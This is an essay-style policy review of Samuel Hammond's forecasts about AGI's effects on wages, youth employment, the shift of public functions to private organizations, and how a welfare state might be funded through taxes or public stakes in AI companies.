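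The shift could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 calculations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Even if a brain performs only 10^15, a billion people together have a thousand times the capacity of those computers. If computing power doubled every year, matching those billion brains would take about ten years. That assumes AI needs as much computing as a brain does, and if it needs less, labor's share falls sooner.

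The guarantee about total wages also weakens if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone without AI would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) puts the chance of this happening at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He argues that people could still find work, but perhaps at wages too low to buy food. Comparative advantage means people can gain from trading with AI, but it doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to live on.

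In the short run, Barnett worries that AI workers might multiply faster than the factories and railways they work with. In his model, with capital's exponent at one third, ten times as many workers sharing the same capital would cut wages by more than half. In the long run, he worries about limited land and energy, though the fall in wages from these looks slower. If natural resources earn 5% of income, a thousandfold rise in both AI workers and machines would lower wages by only about 30%, and better technology could make up for that. Barnett expects better technology to outweigh this effect for many years before running into physical limits, so his one-in-three estimate for the next 20 years is hard to justify by land alone.

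### Hammond's timetable for work

Hammond's scenario in *AI and Leviathan*, from September 2023, also includes dated forecasts for work.

| Years | What Hammond expected for workers |
|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | AI automates a lot of routine office work, with effects like the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s |
| 2028–2031 | Job losses grow in cognitive work as AI learns jobs by watching people do them |
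| 2032–2035 | Teams as small as three people build multibillion-dollar companies, and income shifts from labor to capital |
| 2036–2039 | General-purpose robots spread into manual work, while nursing, education and policing become very expensive |

Hammond expected the knowledge jobs that survive into the early 2030s to split into two groups. Some entrepreneurs would do extremely well, and the best-paid employees would direct large teams of AIs. Most other knowledge workers would have closely monitored jobs, or would depend on personal relationships or some kind of celebrity. He cited the legal profession as a precedent, saying in the interview that lawyers' incomes clustered around $60,000 in the early 1990s and that a second, six-figure cluster appeared at the big firms after the internet arrived.

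Hammond doesn't fit any of the three camps in Tawil's map of the jobs debate. He agrees with the "alarmed" that AI will soon be able to do most office work and that firms will adopt it quickly. Like the "excited", he expects people's spending to create new work.

The timetable is hard to reconcile with the essay he published two months later, where he wrote that the shares of income going to labor and capital stay "highly constant across time", even with a lot of automation. He might mean that income moves toward capital during the upheaval of the 2030s and later moves back. But in the scenario, the 2040s are increasingly "post-scarcity" in everything except land and capital, so the owners of land and capital would hold what is still scarce.

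The two essays also assume different things about AI. In the economic models Hammond cites, labor keeps its share because people still do some task that the economy needs and can't easily improve. A passage he quotes covers only "nearly complete automation", in which people still do some tasks. In his scenario, AI takes over most cognitive tasks, and robots then take over the manual ones. When nursing and policing become very expensive, he expects state and local governments either to pay the higher cost or to switch to AI, and switching would end the Baumol effect in those jobs. On labor's share, the scenario is closer to Restrepo than to Hammond's own growth essay.

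His comments since then mostly fit the scenario. In *The Narrow Path*, a June 2025 interview from the Center for Humane Technology, he saw a market for human-level agents that do routine office work. He also said AI agents would eventually be able to replace hundreds of thousands of federal employees. This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when he stressed how much harder it is to move people out of government jobs than private ones. He didn't return to the question of labor's share.

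### What has happened by 2026

There is little sign of broad job losses. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* (2026), by a colleague on the AI team at Hammond's think tank, reviews the evidence. Johnston and Makridis compared the same industry across American states and found that where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, matched their answers to government records, and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours.

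Young workers are doing worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford tracked millions of Americans using payroll records from ADP. In August 2026, using data through June, they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Policy Gradients also describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who used the résumés of 62 million workers and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI. The firms were hiring fewer junior staff rather than firing the ones they had.

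For decades, recent American graduates were less likely to be unemployed than the average worker, but Policy Gradients reports that their risk is now about a third higher. Their unemployment rate is rising in parallel with that of other young people, though, which suggests that a weak job market explains at least part of the increase. Lambert and Schindler found that the effect of AI on early-career hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Policy Gradients replies that they measured remote work much more precisely than AI use, which would bias the comparison toward remote work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

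AI may have affected freelancers first. Within months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding work on one large platform fell 21% relative to postings for manual work, according to research that Policy Gradients cites.

This only loosely matches Hammond's forecast for 2024 to 2027. He correctly expected AI to affect office work first. But the downsizing of the 1990s put existing employees out of work, while AI so far seems mainly to keep new ones from being hired. His scenario groups workers by type of job and doesn't single out the young.

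Hammond's forecast of job losses from 2028 can't be checked yet, but the assumption behind it already looks doubtful. He argued that AI able to learn a job by watching would fit easily into existing offices, so AGI would arrive before the last fax machine disappeared. Tawil reports that by March 2026, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's in 83% of comparisons on OpenAI's test of common work tasks. If offices could adopt AI as easily as Hammond expected, AI this capable should by now have reduced employment well beyond the youngest workers.

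## What will happen to government and the welfare state, and what should be done?

Hammond expects private organizations to take over much of what American government now does, because they will adopt AI faster than agencies can. He calls this future techno-feudalism. A government that can't collect taxes or run programs also can't insure workers against losing their jobs.

### Why governments do some things themselves

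Hammond's theory comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies employ people when they could hire a contractor for each task. His answer was that contracting has its own costs, because the company has to find the contractor, agree on terms and check the work. When these transaction costs are high, it's cheaper to hire staff and tell them what to do.

In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished, Hammond applies this to states. A factory's neighbors could in principle own the right to clean air and sell the factory permission to pollute. But bargaining with thousands of neighbors would be impractical, so government taxes the pollution instead. If AI made bargaining and monitoring very easy, people could settle more of these problems without government.

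But easier monitoring also helps governments. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the spread of railroads and telegraph lines across the United States between 1817 and 1905. The federal bureaucracy grew once politicians could monitor distant officials. AI could have the same effect, and Hammond accepts that it might let regulators micromanage things they can't currently see.

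We can't, then, predict from transaction costs alone whether AI will shrink government. Hammond gives two other reasons to think it will weaken liberal governments relative to everyone else. Companies adopt AI faster, and constitutional rights stop governments from using some of it. Even if AI made lie detectors 99.999% reliable, for example, the Fifth Amendment would still let a defendant refuse the test. American law also bars employers from forcing lie detector tests on their workers, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce the ban once software could detect lies from a secret recording of someone's face.

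The lie detector is a good example for criminal evidence and surveillance, but much of the government's work is routine. The Constitution doesn't stop the tax agency from using AI to check returns, or a court from using it to sort filings. In those areas, Hammond's forecast depends on agencies being slow, which Congress could change. He presents techno-feudalism as the default if Congress doesn't.

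### From taxi commissions to private cities

In the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond uses ride-sharing as a small-scale example of the kind of change he expects in many other public functions. Cities used to regulate taxis through public commissions. Then smartphones let Uber and Lyft match riders with drivers, adjust prices and collect a rating after every trip. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years.

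| Public function | What goes wrong | What people use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | AI sets off an explosion of lawsuits | Private arbitration with AI judges |
| Food, workplace and product safety | Human inspectors cover less and less of the economy | AI underwriters and platforms that monitor firms |
| Drug approval | New drugs get stuck waiting for approval | Gray markets and state "right to try" laws |
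| Schools | Public schools can't match cheap, personalized AI tutors | High-tech boarding schools and home-based groups |
| Policing | Labor costs soar and quality varies by area | Neighborhood drones and camera networks |

In his scenario, the first three changes happen in 2032–2035 and the last two in 2036–2039. Hammond compares the flood of lawsuits to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks out a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. The courts could be overwhelmed this way without anyone misusing AI. In his Center for Humane Technology interview, he imagined everyone carrying an AI lawyer in their pocket and suing each other constantly, while the courts still used human stenographers.

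In Hammond's scenario, many cities have become company towns by the 2040s, paying for security out of land rents and scanning every car at the entrance. The United States would be a failed state except for scattered places that are still well run. Hammond doesn't think private government is all bad. He points to airports, which search and film everyone who enters, and says privately owned ones tend to be much nicer. A private organization has to compete for customers, and people who dislike its rules can leave, although that option is worth much less to those who can't afford to live anywhere else.

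Ride-sharing is also an unusually easy case. A passenger knows by the end of the trip whether the driver was any good, so ratings work. A patient often can't tell whether a drug helped, which is why regulators demand trials that compare treated people with untreated ones. An AI underwriter would need that kind of evidence too. Private arbitration normally requires both sides to agree to it, and a burglar and his victim have no such agreement. A company that refuses to pay an arbitrator's award will still end up in court.

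Even in New York, the government still regulates ride-hailing. The city's taxi commission licenses Uber drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars. The platforms took over pricing, matching riders with drivers, and much of the quality control, while the city kept the power to decide who could drive. Many agencies seem more likely to end up with a similar split than with the future Hammond describes.

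Hammond expects tax revenue to fall in the early 2030s as income moves from labor to capital and AI accountants design partnerships too complicated for the Internal Revenue Service to untangle. This forecast needs a stronger assumption about tax avoidance than he makes, because the economy is booming in his scenario. If labor's share of income halved while output doubled, total wages and the payroll taxes on them would stay the same, and profits would be much larger. Revenue would fall only if owners avoided tax on a huge scale, so his forecast depends more on avoidance than on the shift in income.

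### Dubai or Denmark?

Hammond's favorite welfare state in 2018 was Denmark's. In a February 2026 interview on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*, he discussed whether liberal democracy can survive AGI. The topics listed in the episode notes include "Why post-AGI states might look more like Dubai than Denmark" and whether twentieth-century social democracy was a "technological aberration". The phrases are Forethought's, but Hammond's earlier work suggests why he might take the idea seriously.

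Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that the Industrial Revolution came as a "package deal". It made people richer but also created new dangers and put people out of work, so countries built bureaucracies to regulate the dangers and welfare states to compensate the workers. Welfare states may also have grown because twentieth-century governments could fund benefits by having large employers withhold tax from wages, and because they needed those workers to run factories and fight wars. If machines did the work, governments would lose an easy source of revenue and workers would lose much of their bargaining power.

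The interview also discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity. The country's oil wealth helps it support its citizens generously without taxing their incomes, and a state that owned a lot of AI might do the same. But citizens are only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. The interviewer suggested that life was probably very different for guest workers. According to a listener who quoted the exchange on Forethought's newsletter page, Hammond replied that conditions there were better than in Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and called Qatar "pretty bad". He then discussed the country's westernized and fairly secular politics.

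That compares guest workers in two Gulf countries, but the question was how guest workers live compared with citizens. The listener also complained that the Emirates is probably backing a militia responsible for mass killings in Sudan's civil war, which makes it a much bleaker model for the future.

Robots could do the work of the guest workers, which would end that injustice. The government would still decide who counts as a citizen and gets a share of the wealth, and it would have less reason to listen to people whose taxes and labor it didn't need. This is a serious problem for Hammond's older theory. In that theory, governments provide social insurance because workers who lose out can vote for something worse, but without elections, how much people get depends on the ruler.

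Hammond didn't treat the Gulf as an ideal in 2023. In his scenario for the 2040s, he grouped Gulf monarchies with Chinese-style police states. The alternative to both, and to anarchy, was an open society with a digital government like Estonia's.

### What Hammond recommends

Estonians use a digital identity to sign documents and file their taxes online, and agencies exchange records through a shared system. Forethought's notes call this "government-as-API". An API is a standard way for one program to request something from another. With a government built like this, a person's AI agent could apply for a building permit and the agency's software could answer immediately.

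This only helps if the software can make the decision. If an official still has to read every application, making applications easier to send will lengthen the queue. The United States also has a lot of basic work to do first. Hammond said staff at the Department of Health and Human Services couldn't share files because they used different systems, and that a friend who had become its chief information officer was trying to fix this.

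Hammond argued in his 2023 essay that liberal democracies must, at a minimum, use AI inside government, give up the functions it makes obsolete, and work out a new social contract. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he said officials should be free to experiment with AI before anyone writes detailed procedures, much as a university might wait to see where students walk before it lays the paths. He also wants government to adopt technology soon after companies do, rather than before them, because agencies that buy a few years too early can get stuck with an inferior version.

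Congress could start by using AI to review bills. Members may get 24 or 48 hours to read a bill of more than a thousand pages, and they could use AI to work out how the bill would affect their state or to find a clause with a hidden purpose. Hammond said most of the congressional offices he talked to were already using ChatGPT regularly, against their own guidelines.

Better software won't be enough where the law sets the procedure. Drug approval requires three phases of human trials. Hammond argues that even if computer models of the body could one day predict a drug's effects accurately, the Food and Drug Administration couldn't rely on them until Congress changed the law. Other agencies may have nothing left to do. Hammond isn't sure the country would need a highway safety agency if every car drove itself and nobody died in traffic, but he expects closing such agencies to be one of the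 biggest fights.

Hammond said that if he had a magic wand, he would impose stricter safety rules on the companies building AGI and declare a "jubilee" on most existing regulation in other industries. He thinks those existing regulations are out of date. AI could also make them harsher without anyone voting for the change. According to Forethought's notes, the 2026 interview also covered why perfect enforcement of existing laws would be effectively totalitarian. For example, most drivers sometimes break speed limits and would object to being fined every time.

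#### Why these are second-best policies

Hammond thinks every available response to AI involves giving something up. He asks people to imagine that everyone suddenly has X-ray glasses. People could get used to having no privacy, line their homes with metal, or let the government confiscate the glasses and keep a few for itself. He expects some mixture of the three. He thinks AI probably makes some kind of surveillance state inevitable, so he would rather debate its limits than try to prevent it.

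He also no longer believes that a weaker state automatically makes people freer. He takes this view from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe liberty as a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its people to restrain and one too weak to protect them. Switzerland is very decentralized and very free, but in Afghanistan a weak state allowed the Taliban to provide order instead.

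The hardest part is getting an American government to change at all. Hammond had thought it would take something like the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team under Elon Musk that the second Trump administration sent into federal agencies, because DOGE was free of the usual political constraints. By June 2025 he was calling the results "a huge mixed bag". He credited DOGE with useful modernization that got little attention, but also called it a bull in a china shop. He said it targeted the foreign aid agency first because the president had ordered a pause on foreign aid.

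That explanation is not very reassuring, because a second-best policy has to work with the politicians a country actually has. A team strong enough to get around the normal obstacles to reform can also get around the normal checks on power, and it will use that strength for whatever the president wants.

Hammond's 2018 argument that people without income security vote for protection is a problem for the jubilee. Licensing rules and other regulations protect a lot of jobs. If the government abolished these rules just as AI was threatening the same workers, his theory predicts a furious demand to bring them back, unless those workers already had another source of security.

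### Would his 2018 welfare state survive AGI?

Neither these two parts of *AI and Leviathan* nor the Center for Humane Technology interview proposes a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, or public ownership of AI companies. They also don't return to the design principles of Hammond's 2018 paper, some of which clearly suit an economy with AGI better than others.

Cash would still be useful, and universal benefits would matter more if almost anyone could lose their job. Hammond's rule that benefits should follow the person and not the employer would also matter more, since people who can't find work can't get health insurance through a job.

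Hammond's plan to tie working-age benefits to past employment would work badly, because people who can't find a first job would have no contributions to draw on. Requiring years of residence instead could still reassure voters about immigrants claiming benefits. Canada's basic old-age pension already depends on how long a person has lived in the country, whether or not they ever had a job.

Retraining and help with job searches are also useful only if there are better jobs to find. There may be for years, while AI can do some jobs but not others. During that time, wage insurance could also help by paying part of the difference when someone loses a job and has to take one that pays less. If AI eventually caps wages across the economy, there would be no better-paid occupation to retrain for.

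Insurance also works best when only a few members of the pool need help at once. A fund that collects from workers can support the 5% who are unemployed, but it couldn't support most workers at the same time. AGI could lower nearly everyone's wages in the same decade, so the money would have to come from the owners of capital.

Paying for a welfare state would be easier than ever, provided that the government could collect the taxes and wanted to spend them on ordinary people. In the earlier example, where 100 people work alongside 900 machines and earn 10% of the income, a 10% tax on the machine owners' income, shared among the 100 people, would raise their incomes by about 90%. With 9,900 machines, a 1% tax would roughly double their incomes.

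### Sharing the income from AI

In a June 2026 essay for Epoch AI, the economists Phil Trammell and Anson Ho compared how proposals for universal benefits would distribute money, setting aside how the state would raise it. They point out that inequality could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive, because a larger share of income would go to capital. Hammond's scenario suggests that raising money for benefits would be harder than distributing it, since he expects AI to help the rich hide their income.

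The government could get around this by taking shares in the companies instead of taxing their profits every year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, which they would pay in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). The fund would get the same return per share as any other shareholder, even if the companies used accounting to lower their taxable profits. But a one-time tax misses companies founded later, so the fund would own none of the tiny, hugely valuable startups in Hammond's scenario unless it bought shares in them.

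The bill's precedent is Alaska, which has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund for decades. According to Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the payment was $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. These amounts vary too much for people to rely on them for rent. Paying even the lowest of them to everyone in the country would cost about $340 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $8.5 trillion to cover that.

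President Trump has also proposed that the government take a stake in AI companies, though by mid-June the White House hadn't said how large the stake should be or what purpose it would serve. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the equity into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. It would be harder for a later government to take money from accounts in people's own names than from a common fund. The accounts fit Hammond's principle that benefits should follow the person, but they wouldn't help a 45-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job to AI.

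A dividend also serves a different purpose from insurance. Alaska pays the same amount to a surgeon and to someone laid off last week, and it can pay less in a bad year for the fund. Unemployment insurance pays people when they lose their income, which is when, in Hammond's theory, they are most likely to turn against markets. While most people still earn a living from work, a modest dividend would be a poor substitute for unemployment insurance. If wages ever became a small part of national income, the dividend would have to be large enough to live on.
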